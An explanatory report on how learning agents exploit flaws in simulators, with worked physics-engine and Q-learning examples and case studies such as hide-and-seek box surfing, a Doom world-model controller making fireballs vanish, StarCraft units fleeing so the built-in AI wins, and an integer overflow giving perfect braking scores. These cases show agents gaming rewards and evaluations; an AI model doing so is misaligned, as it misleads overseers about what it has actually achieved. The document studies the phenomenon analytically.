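# Why a physics-engine bug and a law of nature look the same to a learning agent

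## What a learning agent receives from a simulated world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, gets back a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand stories about surprising results in machine learning, credits the method with superhuman play at Go and poker, and with work outside games such as steering balloons through the atmosphere.

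Much of the training happens in simulation, because a simulated robot has no physical parts to break and can run faster than real time. The physics engine, the program that moves the simulated objects, only approximates real mechanics. Agents sometimes learn to exploit the approximation, for instance by slipping through a wall that should have stopped them. Designers call the unintended fault in the program a bug and its visible effect a glitch. Whether the agent could tell a bug from the intended physics depends first on what information it receives.

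### A robot, a wall and a goal

Suppose a designer wants a wheeled robot, 30 cm wide, to cross a flat floor and reach a goal on the other side of a wall. The wall is 5 cm thick and has an opening at its far end, and the designer expects the robot to learn to drive around through the opening.

The agent here is the program that chooses the motor commands, not the robot. The environment is everything that takes those commands and returns something. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter that sets out the standard formalism, places in the environment whatever the agent cannot change at will. That includes the floor and the wall, but also the robot's own motors and sensors and the calculation of the reward.

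The state is a full description of the environment at one instant. For a physics engine, this is a list of numbers, mostly positions and velocities. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the technical chapter in the manual of an engine for robotics research, also includes the internal condition of the motors and a few other values, such as the previous step's accelerations, which the equation solver uses as a starting point. An observation is the part of this information that the agent receives, perhaps the robot's position and some distance readings. An action is a motor command the agent chooses. After each action, the agent also receives a reward, which is a single number. Designers of maze tasks often set it to −1 for every step before the exit, so that the quickest way out scores best, and the wall task can use the same scheme. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to the goal or a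 time limit, after which the environment resets. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed.

One more term ties these together. The transition function is the rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes it with the reward included:

p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. (Summing over r gives the probability of the next state alone.) The probabilities depend on nothing earlier than s and a, so the state has to include anything from the past that still makes a difference. The wall's stopping the robot is a fact about p. When the robot is pressed against the near side and commanded to drive forward, nearly all the probability is on next states in which it is still on the near side.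 If there is some position and command from which the robot comes out on the far side, that is also a fact about p. The word "dynamics" covers both, since it means how the environment in fact behaves.

### One cycle of a physics engine

For a simulated robot, the engine calculates each next state from the present one, in steps of a few thousandths or hundredths of a second, and nobody writes p out in full. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) defines a simulation as a rollout, the sequence of states that follows as a policy keeps choosing actions. In the paper's equations, the function that produces each new state represents the time-stepper and the equation solver. The transition function therefore includes the numerical method and its approximations.

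The engine starts each cycle by adding up the forces on each body and dividing by the body's mass to get an acceleration, as the small custom engine behind *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (2016) did at every one-millisecond step. Treating the forces as constant until the next step is an approximation, because real forces change as things move. *Evolution Gym* (2022), a benchmark for soft robots built from small cells, fixes its contact forces before each time step because they take a lot of computation.

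Next the engine advances velocities and positions. The usual recipe, semi-implicit Euler, updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the body:

v(t+h) = v(t) + h·a(t)

q(t+h) = q(t) + h·v(t+h)

Here q is position, v velocity, a acceleration and h the time step. Suppose the robot weighs 10 kg, moves at 1 m/s, and its motors push with 50 N, so it accelerates at 5 m/s². After a step of 0.02 seconds the new velocity is 1.1 m/s, which moves the robot 2.2 cm. Newton's equations give 2.1 cm. Explicit Euler, which moves the body with the old velocity, gives 2.0 cm. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) classes both methods as first-order approximations that differ only in which velocity moves the body. Both replace continuous motion with jumps. Shorter jumps take more computing time, so the designer has to compromise on a step length.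 The manual for Box2D, a two-dimensional engine for games, recommends a step of 1/60 of a second with four sub-steps inside it.

Then the engine looks for overlaps. The simplest check looks only at where each body is after a jump and ignores the path it took. At 20 m/s the robot would cover 40 cm in a step of 0.02 seconds. That is more than its own width plus the thickness of the wall, so it could be wholly in front of the wall at one step and wholly behind it at the next. Programmers call this tunneling. To prevent it, the Box2D engine can interpolate the motion of two bodies to find the moment of impact, but according to its FAQ, it doesn't do this for pairs of bodies that both move freely.

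Shapes are approximate too. MuJoCo draws a mesh as the user made it, but for collisions it replaces the mesh with its convex hull, the shape it would have if tightly wrapped. If the designer of the wall task models the wall as a single mesh with a doorway in the middle, the image shows a doorway, but the robot bumps into it as if it were solid. Building the wall from several convex pieces avoids this.

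The engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. *Evolution Gym* applies a force in proportion to the depth of the overlap. Other engines solve equations for all the contacts at once by repeated rough correction, which leaves an error whenever the solver stops early. Box2D works this way, and its slow-moving shapes may overlap slightly for a few steps, or for longer in a tall stack. MuJoCo's contacts are soft by design. Its developers regard their equations and those for perfectly hard contact as "different approximations to physical reality", each with its own weaknesses.

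Not all real engines follow this order. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which presents a new contact engine, mainstream robotics simulators detect collisions, resolve the contacts, and then move the bodies, and MuJoCo likewise solves for contact forces before it updates positions. The difference is smaller than it looks, because each step detects and corrects any overlap produced by the previous step's motion.

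Finally, the environment reads some quantities from the state and passes them to the agent as an observation. The agent therefore gets only selected numbers at isolated instants, some of which may be out of date. For example, a controller that reads MuJoCo's list of contacts before calling the next step gets values that are one step old.

These approximations don't have to make the simulated world erratic. MuJoCo and Box2D are both deterministic. If a user saves MuJoCo's complete state, reloads it and repeats the step with the same inputs, the next state is identical, including any errors left by the approximations. A robot that passes through a wall from a certain state will do so again from that state with the same inputs, and learning needs this kind of repetition. MuJoCo guarantees this only within one version, so the same commands may produce a different result after an update.

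### How learning uses what comes back

An agent has to learn from what the environment returns at each step. Gymnasium's *Env*, the reference page for a programming interface between agents and environments, lists these returns as an observation, a reward, two flags for the end of an episode, and a dictionary of diagnostic information.

A model-free agent adjusts its policy directly, or adjusts estimates of how much reward will follow from each action. One standard rule for such estimates, Q-learning, is

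Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the total reward that follows action a in state s. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. In this example, γ is 1 and α is 0.1. Driving round the wall takes about 400 steps, so at one spot beside the wall the estimate for "drive forward" is −400. One day the robot drives forward there and ends up on the far side, where the estimate for the best action is −60. The bracketed term is −1 − 60 + 400 = 339, so the estimate rises to −366.1. A few dozen repetitions bring it close to −61. The rule's inputs are the state, the action, the reward and the next state, so every number in the calculation would be the same if the designer had built a door at that spot.

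A model-based agent also learns to predict the next state. Its training procedure compares each prediction with the state the engine returned and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The agent can then try sequences of actions inside the model and pick the one with the best predicted result. When the robot first comes through the wall, the prediction error is large, but after enough examples it is small. The error is the same whether or not anyone meant the engine to return that state.

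So neither kind of agent receives a signal showing what caused a transition or whether anyone intended it. In MuJoCo, for example, the engine checks at each step for invalid or extremely large values, which indicate that the calculation has broken down. If it finds any, it resets the state and raises a warning. The person running the program can read the warning, but unless somebody passes it on, the agent gets only an observation showing the robot back in its starting configuration.

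The flags for the end of an episode come closest to an exception. Older versions of the interface had a single "done" flag, which, according to Gymnasium, could mean that the agent had solved the task, time had run out, or the physics simulation had entered an invalid state. The newer interface separates endings that belong to the task from cut-offs imposed from outside it, such as a time limit. This identifies some endings as products of the setup, but it covers only where episodes stop, and learning algorithms use it mainly to get their value estimates right. A designer could give the agent more information by writing "contact solver failed" into the diagnostic dictionary and passing that to the agent along with the distance readings. The interface doesn't require such an entry, and someone would first have to decide which transitions count as failures.

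### What the designer has

The designer of the wall task can read in the source code that collisions use convex hulls. She also knows that she intended the robot to drive round. Often she has a target system too, the real thing that the simulator should imitate. Here that is perhaps a robot in a warehouse, and she can check whether it passes through walls. Dharna and colleagues rely on this kind of knowledge when they describe agents that break the "intended constraints" of a training environment and do what its developers thought impossible, because both the intentions and the expectations are the developers'.

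She can also change the program by thickening the wall, halving the time step, or replacing the engine. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) replaced the engine in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, training agents on a task in one engine and testing them on the same task in another. On a pole-balancing task with a top score of 200, agents trained with an algorithm called TD3 in the Bullet engine averaged 182 there and 2.4 in MuJoCo. Agents trained in MuJoCo averaged 199 there and 112 in Bullet. The two versions of the task may differ in more than their engines' arithmetic, so we cannot tell from the scores what the agents had come to depend on. But the experimenters could see that something in the behaviour was specific to one version because they could compare the two. An agent in training had only one version, so it could not make that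 comparison.

The designer's view also has gaps. MuJoCo's developers complain that many popular engines use poorly documented shortcuts, which make their equations of motion hard to characterize. An agent also need not be ignorant of its environment, since *Finite Markov Decision Processes* draws the line between the two at the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent might know exactly how its environment works and still find the task hard, as a person may understand a Rubik's cube and fail to solve it.

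Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro open their paper by demanding that agents learn about the environment but not about the physics engine that generates it. A page later they describe an environment as nothing but the laws of physics that turn actions into consequences. An agent with a single engine receives those laws and the engine's quirks in the same numbers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems, makes a related point about an agent that finds a programming error in the code that computes its reward. From the agent's point of view, "this is not a bug, but simply how the ...". This report examines the same claim about physics, that "simulator artifact" is the designer's category and that a hole in the collision code and a law of motion have the same standing for the agent. That raises the question of what an agent would need, beyond an accurate prediction that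 the wall gives way at a certain spot, to represent that fact as a product of how somebody built its world.

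## What agents have done with collision glitches and numerical errors

Most of the known cases of agents exploiting a simulator come from researchers who were trying to do something else. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published 26 such stories, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists involved. The collection is a sequel to one from 2018 about evolutionary algorithms. Because the stories were chosen for being surprising, they show what a search process can find, but not how often it happens. Most of the cases below are several years old, with the earliest from 1997, and none involves a language model.

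The collection separates agents that exploit a badly written reward from agents that exploit a flaw in the environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Most of the cases here involve flaws in the environment.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo engine. The arena held one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and a random layout of walls and rooms. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of it. After that, the hiders got +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite.

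Each agent received the positions and velocities of the visible objects and players in front of it. It also received the sizes of the boxes, readings from 30 range sensors, and the time left before the seekers could move. It could push itself along the floor, turn, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place. During training, a second network that estimated future reward received the full state. Even the full state described only the game, not what the designers expected the players to do.

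The first exploit did not require a physics error. According to Dharna and colleagues, the floor in early versions went on forever, so the hiders always won by grabbing a wall and running backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. In OpenAI's captions, as listed in a Packt Hub news report, hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only "in rare cases". The original paper suggests that the behaviour depended on the layout. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and left one hider against one seeker, the hiders ran off behind boxes in two of the three versions they tried. The designers responded by putting walls around the arena and adding a reward of −10 for any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square.

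The best-known exploit took much longer to appear. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues thought no new strategies would follow. Quanta Magazine reported that they had predicted the chasing and the forts, but not what came next. By 380 million games, or about 91 billion time steps, the seekers had learned what the team named "box surfing", which meant bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing on top of it, and riding it to the shelter.

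A person standing on a box can't move it by holding on and pulling, because every force on the box comes with an equal and opposite force on the person. In this game, the environment moved agents by applying an outside force to them, so they didn't need to push against anything or even touch the ground. If an agent on top of a box held on to it, the force moved both of them. The flaw lay in how the designers had connected the agent's commands to its body, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as a bug in the physics simulator. As far as the published accounts show, MuJoCo calculated the resulting motion correctly.

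The hiders responded to box surfing by learning to lock every box before they built their shelter. The designers left box surfing in and counted it as the fifth of six stages in the emergence of tool use. At the end of their paper, they also listed it among the "small inaccuracies" that future environments should avoid.

The ramps led to two more exploits. Hiders pushed a ramp into the corner of the arena at the right angle until it went through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. OpenAI attributed the hiders' trick to MuJoCo's contact physics. This would fit the engine's soft contacts, which let bodies overlap under pressure, although the accounts don't trace the failure to a particular step of the calculation. In its post on the project, OpenAI warned that agents "quite often" find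 an unintended way to exploit the environment or the physics engine, and Baker and colleagues named preventing such behaviour as a subject for future research.

The learning rule made actions more likely when they led to more reward than the second network had estimated. Dragging a ramp away and locking it kept the seekers out, and so did pushing it through the wall, so the rule could reinforce both for the same reason. We don't know whether the trained network distinguished between them beyond what it needed to carry them out. Baker and colleagues used five new tasks to test what their agents had learned. Hide-and-seek training helped slightly on three, including one in which the agent had to lock a box and return to its starting point. It did slightly worse than training for exploration on a test of counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. The tests measured memory and skill with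 objects, but not whether an agent treated a wall that lets ramps through as unusual.

### A wall with no collision mesh

Game studios have used this tendency to find bugs before players do. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts built a small test level in which one wall had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that an engine checks for contact. The wall appeared on the screen, but a player could walk through it.

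The agent had to reach a series of goals. It received its position relative to the goal, its velocity and orientation, a few facts such as whether it was touching the ground, and 12 distance readings from rays cast in various directions. It got a small reward for every movement towards the goal and an equal penalty for every movement away. For comparison, the researchers ran a scripted agent that followed a navigation mesh, a map of walkable routes prepared in advance. The scripted agent never used the shortcut. The learning agent wandered evenly over the whole level at first, but by the end of training it took a nearly optimal path straight through the wall. It needed about 88 million frames to reach 80% of the maximum reward. In a second level, the researchers planted five spots where a player would get stuck, and all five showed up on a map of where the agents ran out of time.

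The purpose of this exercise was to find the hole, so nobody had to patch anything. Bergdahl and colleagues argue that learning agents are good at this because, unlike human testers, they have "no prior understanding" of how a game is meant to work. That describes the agent at the start of training, but not necessarily after 88 million frames.

The agent may not have detected a wall. In many game engines, rays register only objects that have collision shapes. If the test level worked that way, the agent's distance readings showed an open gap, and the wall was visible only to people watching the screen. If the rays did register the wall, the agent must have learned that this wall doesn't block movement. The paths recorded in the paper would look the same in both cases.

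An agent can also avoid a glitch without recognising it as one. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to play Minecraft from videos of human players and then trained further by trial and error. By clicking on an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, an agent could make the item appear without crafting it. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. An agent that had learned from a broad range of videos kept using the glitch and failed to learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe. Another agent, which had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, didn't develop the habit. The researchers attribute the difference to the second agent's greater initial skill at real crafting, which leads to tools and larger rewards later on. Those larger rewards are enough to explain its behaviour, so avoiding the glitch doesn't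 show that it knew the items were fake.

### An aircraft brake and a number too large to store

The oldest case comes from genetic programming, which scores each computer program in a population, then recombines and randomly alters the better ones to make the next generation. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, used it to produce controllers for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The plane catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the controller sets the braking pressure on the drums to suit the plane's energy. The simulated planes weighed between 4 and 25 tonnes and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. A good controller would stop them smoothly, within the limits of the brakes, the airframe and the pilot.

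In 1997, Feldt evolved programs to control a cable system that stops landing planes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which places the system on an aircraft carrier, reports that he expected to wait many generations for a decent solution, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs produced forces too large for the simulator to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. A 16-bit counter does the same thing. It can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0. As a result, the simulator sometimes recorded no force when the hook caught the cable, and therefore no stress on the plane or pilot, which earned a perfect score. A real plane would have met an enormous force. The paper calls this a floating-point overflow, but in standard floating-point arithmetic a number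 that is too large becomes infinity. Rolling over is typical of integers, so the calculation probably used an integer somewhere.

In his 1998 paper on 80 evolved controllers, Feldt warned that the scoring program has to be free from errors. He called it "a single point of failure" because it evaluates every candidate.

The overflow appeared within a few generations, while box surfing took hundreds of millions of games. Random variation can probably reach the overflow more easily. A program can cause an overflow just by setting a very high pressure, whereas a seeker has to find a box, move it to a ramp, climb on it and hold on, in that order. We can therefore infer little about how clever an exploit is from how quickly a search finds it.

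The controller also seems not to have needed any information about how computers store numbers, since a program that always commanded extreme pressure would have scored well without it. Selection connected the program to the overflow by keeping programs that triggered the error and discarding others. The program itself need not contain any trace of that history.

### Fireballs in a learned model of Doom

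The agents described so far exploited code that people wrote. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) instead trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a game. In the game, a scenario from Doom, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

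Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 attempts by a player that acted at random. One network learned from these recordings to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable weights, entirely on the second network's predictions instead of the game itself. The researchers put the controller into the real game only after this training. The controller's inputs were the compressed frame and the second network's hidden state, the running memory it uses to make predictions.

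In some attempts during early experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. The real game has no such move. The predicting network had learned only from random play, so its predictions went wrong in situations that random play had rarely or never produced, and the search rewarded the controller for reaching those situations. Ha and Schmidhuber also blamed the controller's access to the hidden state, which was like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

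They responded by making the learned game less predictable. The predicting network gives a probability for each of several possible outcomes, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice between them is. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one 100 times in the real game. The table gives the average scores and the spread across attempts.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
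|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived for nearly the whole minute inside the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 1.15, they did better in the real game than in the model and beat the best score on the public leaderboard at the time, 820. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controllers learned less from it, although their results in the real game varied less.

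In the top row, at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did, because the network never moved from the outcomes without fireballs to those with them. Those controllers never met a fireball, so they hadn't learned a trick for putting fireballs out, even though the row looks like the clearest example of cheating. A high score in the simulator and a low score in the real game can therefore mean either that the agent exploited an error or that its training left out the hard part. The evidence for exploitation here is what Ha and Schmidhuber saw the early controller do.

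Dharna and colleagues write that the blind spots of a learned model effectively become "new laws of physics" for an agent trained inside it. This controller had more direct access to its simulator than any other agent described here, because its inputs included the simulator's memory. But it received that memory as a list of numbers next to the compressed picture, and computed its action as a weighted sum of the two. Nothing in its training required it to treat the memory as part of a simulator or the picture as a view of a room. The predicting network also ran alongside the real game, so the controller received the same two kinds of numbers there.

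### StarCraft units that ran away

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit, and the team has to defeat an opposing army. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments, which gave no extra rewards for partial progress. The rewards went up, and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the "field of control", the area in which the agents' commands took effect. The software then handed the units back to the game's built-in AI, which was good enough to win the battles.

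The exploit depended on a rule in the software that connects the learning agents to the game, not on a failed collision or calculation. The developers fixed it by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Other agents in the same set of battles received a reward for inflicting damage, and they learned to let certain enemies regenerate their shields so that the agents could damage those enemies again.

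The built-in AI had been part of the agents' environment from the beginning, though the researchers thought of it as standing outside the task. The agents could learn to run in a certain direction simply because doing so tended to come before a win. They didn't need to know that somebody else would do the fighting, although Dharna and colleagues' title for the story, "StarCraft II Agents Outsource Combat", suggests they knew. Foerster's account doesn't include what the agents observed after they crossed the line, so we can't tell whether their policies responded to the handover.

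Dharna and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning algorithms do not differentiate between engaging with a simulation and exploiting the software around it. This is right about the algorithms, but a trained network could still contain the distinction. Networks can learn information they weren't rewarded for learning, and the StarCraft researchers studied behaviour without looking inside the networks.

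### A radio that evolved by accident

In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported a similar result without a simulator. According to Dharna and colleagues, Bird and Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady supply of power into a regular wave. An evolutionary algorithm set the switches that connected the transistors on a circuit board. To make the problem harder, the experimenters left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm. The scoring program rewarded any output signal, a frequency close to 25 kHz, and steadiness. It sampled the output for 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency. The circuit was not supposed to need any input except power.

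One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its frequency jumped around. Bird and Layzell worked out that it was a radio receiver rather than an oscillator. It used the conducting tracks of the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to pass. The experimenters concluded that evolution in real hardware can exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior", and that such characteristics exist throughout the laboratory.

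The fireballs in the Doom model disappeared because a network made bad predictions, whereas the radio worked because of electromagnetism, a law of nature. Both searches nevertheless ran in the same way, by varying candidates, scoring them and keeping the better ones. The radio circuit also depended on its setup as much as the Doom controller did. It needed the computers nearby and the short sampling window, and it would presumably have failed in an empty building.

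The circuit is also the easiest of these cases to judge by its internal structure. It consisted of transistors and switches, and although it exploited the laboratory, the computers and the scoring program, there is no reason to think that any part of it represented them. A trained neural network has far more capacity to model its own training setup, but the fact that it exploits the setup is not enough to show that it has such a model.

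## What makes a regularity a bug

The hide-and-seek ramp, the Doom monsters, and the StarCraft battles could all be considered artifacts of a simulation, but for different reasons. The ramp slid through a wall, which its designers hadn't intended. The monsters never fired, unlike those in the real game. The battles, which the game's built-in AI won, misled the researchers about what their agents had learned.

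Whether a regularity is a bug, a mismatch, or an experimental artifact depends on how it relates to something outside it. A bug is a departure from a specification (a statement of how a program should behave) or from what the designer intended. A mismatch is a difference between a simulator and the system it imitates, called its target. An experimental artifact is an effect of the apparatus that a researcher mistakes for an effect of the thing under study.

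### Specifications and theories

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, asks what makes a statement a specification. His example is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others without remainder. For 18 and 12 it is 6. Gcd(x, y, z) holds when z divides both x and y and no larger number does. If P(x, y, z) means that a program returns z for the inputs x and y, then the program agrees with the definition when

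P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z), for all x, y and z

Suppose a program returns 3 for 18 and 12, whose greatest common divisor is 6. The program doesn't match the definition, but logic alone doesn't settle which has to change. A programmer asked to compute greatest common divisors keeps the definition and repairs the program. Turner imagines someone who finds the program on a piece of paper, in a language she doesn't know, and runs it to find out what it does. She guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. When it returns 3, she changes her guess and leaves the program alone. The definition is a specification for the programmer and a theory for the finder. Turner calls this a difference in the "direction of governance".

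In the wall task, the sentence "the robot can't pass through the wall" can be a requirement for the simulator or a prediction about it. When the robot comes out on the far side, the designer keeps the requirement and fixes the collision code. An agent that had learned to predict that the wall would hold changes its prediction instead. Similarly, in Q-learning, a surprising transition changes the estimate Q(s, a), but the update rule doesn't alter the transition function.

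Turner distinguishes the two cases by which side changes after a disagreement. That test applies unchanged to a learning rule, even though he is writing about people's attitudes towards a statement and a learning rule need not have attitudes.

People sometimes revise specifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* mentions cases where the specified system turns out to be physically impossible or too expensive, and cases where the specification fails to capture what the clients wanted. In the last case, the clients' intention overrules the written text, but it is harder to check because it exists only in their heads.

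Often nobody has written down the rules a simulated world is meant to follow. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post about agents that satisfy the literal wording of a task without achieving its purpose, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe that the assumptions behind a task are often details the designer never thought of. Probably nobody at OpenAI had written down that players mustn't ride on boxes they are holding. The designers then have to decide afterwards whether the behaviour is a bug, and they may not settle on one answer. Baker and colleagues, for example, treated this box surfing both as tool use and as an inaccuracy.

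### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that software can't, strictly speaking, malfunction. They distinguish two ways a thing can go wrong. It dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its kind, like a starter motor with missing teeth. It misfunctions when it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

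A worn starter motor performs worse than others of its type, but copies of a program all contain the same instructions, so no copy performs worse than the rest unless the hardware fails. If a programmer wants x × y and writes x + y by mistake, every copy correctly adds the two numbers. Floridi and colleagues place the error in the design and say we should judge the running program against the addition it performs.

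People also count unintended side effects as bugs. In 2008, an update to the online game EVE Online used a file with the same name as one that the operating system needs at start-up, and several thousand computers would no longer boot. Every copy of the update had the same conflict, so there was no normal copy for comparison.

Floridi and colleagues allow that a program can misfunction in comparison with another program for the same job. For example, a word processor misfunctions if it restarts whenever the user indents text in a right-to-left language and a rival doesn't. A referee asked what would follow if the faulty word processor were the only one in the world. Floridi and colleagues replied that we can compare it with a possible version that meets the same functional requirements and doesn't restart. So the comparison still needs a list of requirements that someone has to draw up.

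Most programmers would still call the adding program buggy. This is compatible with the view of Floridi and colleagues, who only deny that the fault lies in the program as it runs. A learning agent also interacts with the program as it runs, whatever the designer wanted it to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal theory of function, on which a thing's function is whatever its physical make-up enables it to do, regardless of what anyone wants it to do. If a phone app for blocking call centres starts to block the owner's friends, the theory implies that the app has gained a new function. Philosophers object that the theory leaves no room for malfunction. Similarly, an agent that knows nothing about designers can learn what a wall does, including where it gives way, without learning what the wall is for.

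### The test-oracle problem

Software testers also face this gap. A computer can generate millions of test inputs, but testers also need a procedure for telling whether each result is right, which they call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a function from a sequence of inputs and observed responses to "true" or "false". The function is partial, so it gives no verdict for some sequences.

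They also define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts. Except in trivial cases, nobody has access to the ground truth. If there is no usable specification either, a human tester has to judge the results.

An agent's history of actions and observations is a sequence of this kind, but without the verdicts. The reward doesn't supply them, because it measures progress on the task. In Feldt's simulator, for example, an overflow earned a perfect score.

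Some testers try to recover a specification from a program's behaviour. They run the program many times, infer rules that hold across the runs, and use the rules to check later runs. One such tool, GUITAR, assumes that the current version is correct. This helps to catch later versions that behave differently, but the inferred rules also include the effects of any bug in the current version. People can filter the rules afterwards, though not very well. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Daikon, a program that infers such rules, in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

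An agent that learns to predict its environment is doing something close to this, with no one to filter the result.

### Simulator and target

A program can meet its specification and still be a poor imitation. MuJoCo's manual documents its use of convex hulls, so the doorway they block isn't a bug in MuJoCo. But the blocked doorway is a mismatch if the simulator is meant to imitate a warehouse with open doorways.

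Write p_sim(s′ | s, a) for the simulator's transition function and p_target(s′ | s, a) for the target's. The two functions need a common list of states before anyone can compare them. A warehouse contains dust, draughts and worn tyres, whereas the simulator's state is a short list of numbers, so somebody has to decide which real situations count as state s. After that, one way to measure the mismatch is

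d(s, a) = ½ Σ |p_sim(s′ | s, a) − p_target(s′ | s, a)|

The sum is over the possible next states. The result is 0 if the two functions are identical for action a in state s, and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

Suppose the simulated robot is pressed against the wall and drives forward. Random variation in its motors lets it through on 3 tries in 10. The real wall is brick, and the real robot never gets through. If we sort the next states into "near side" and "far side", the mismatch is ½ × (|0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0|) = 0.3. Now suppose the warehouse instead has a curtain of heavy plastic strips at that spot, and the real robot pushes through it on 3 tries in 10. The simulator is unchanged, but the mismatch is now 0.

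For any simulator, the mismatch d is 0 everywhere if the target has the same transition function, and greater than 0 in any state where the target differs. Both cases are possible with the same p_sim, so p_sim alone doesn't determine d. By the same reasoning, neither does p_target alone. An agent trained only in the simulator has data about p_sim but not p_target, so it can't calculate d from that data.

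If a robot moves 2.2 cm in the simulator and 2.1 cm in reality, the formula would count this as a complete disagreement because the two resulting states are different. Small numerical errors are better measured in centimetres. Every simulator differs from reality by some amount, and whether a millimetre matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the robot.

In Turner's terms, a simulator is a theory of its target, so we revise the simulator when the two disagree. In the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon treated a program that simulated human problem-solving as an empirical theory, and revised it when its steps differed from those a human subject reported. The philosopher Paul Thagard objected that programs are odd theories because they also contain details of the programming language that are not part of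 the system they simulate. A physics engine has many such details, including its time step and the point at which its solver stops.

The designer therefore has a reason to change the code if it doesn't match her specification, and a separate reason if it doesn't match the warehouse. In both cases, the agent corrects its predictions to match what the code does.

### Effects of the apparatus

While studying a synthetic biology laboratory at Princeton, the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen noticed two researchers returning repeatedly to a peer review that had called their main result an artifact. They thought the reviewer had misunderstood the word. According to WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition of an experimental artifact in the philosophy of science, found none, and wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver.

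Their definition has a causal part and a pragmatic part. An instrument should connect the thing under study to the data through a chain of causes, and an artifact arises when another process enters and disrupts that chain. Which chain is the right one depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones produce a sparkling pattern on a sonogram. An anatomist would treat the sparkles as an artifact, since kidneys contain nothing that sparkles, while a medical researcher would treat them as a result, since they show that something in the kidney is scattering the sound waves in a distinctive way.

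The StarCraft experiments fit both parts. The researchers read the rising reward as a measure of how well their agents fought, but the built-in AI was responsible for the wins. That causal fact doesn't depend on anyone's interests. However, a researcher who wanted to know how good the built-in AI was could have used the same rewards as data.

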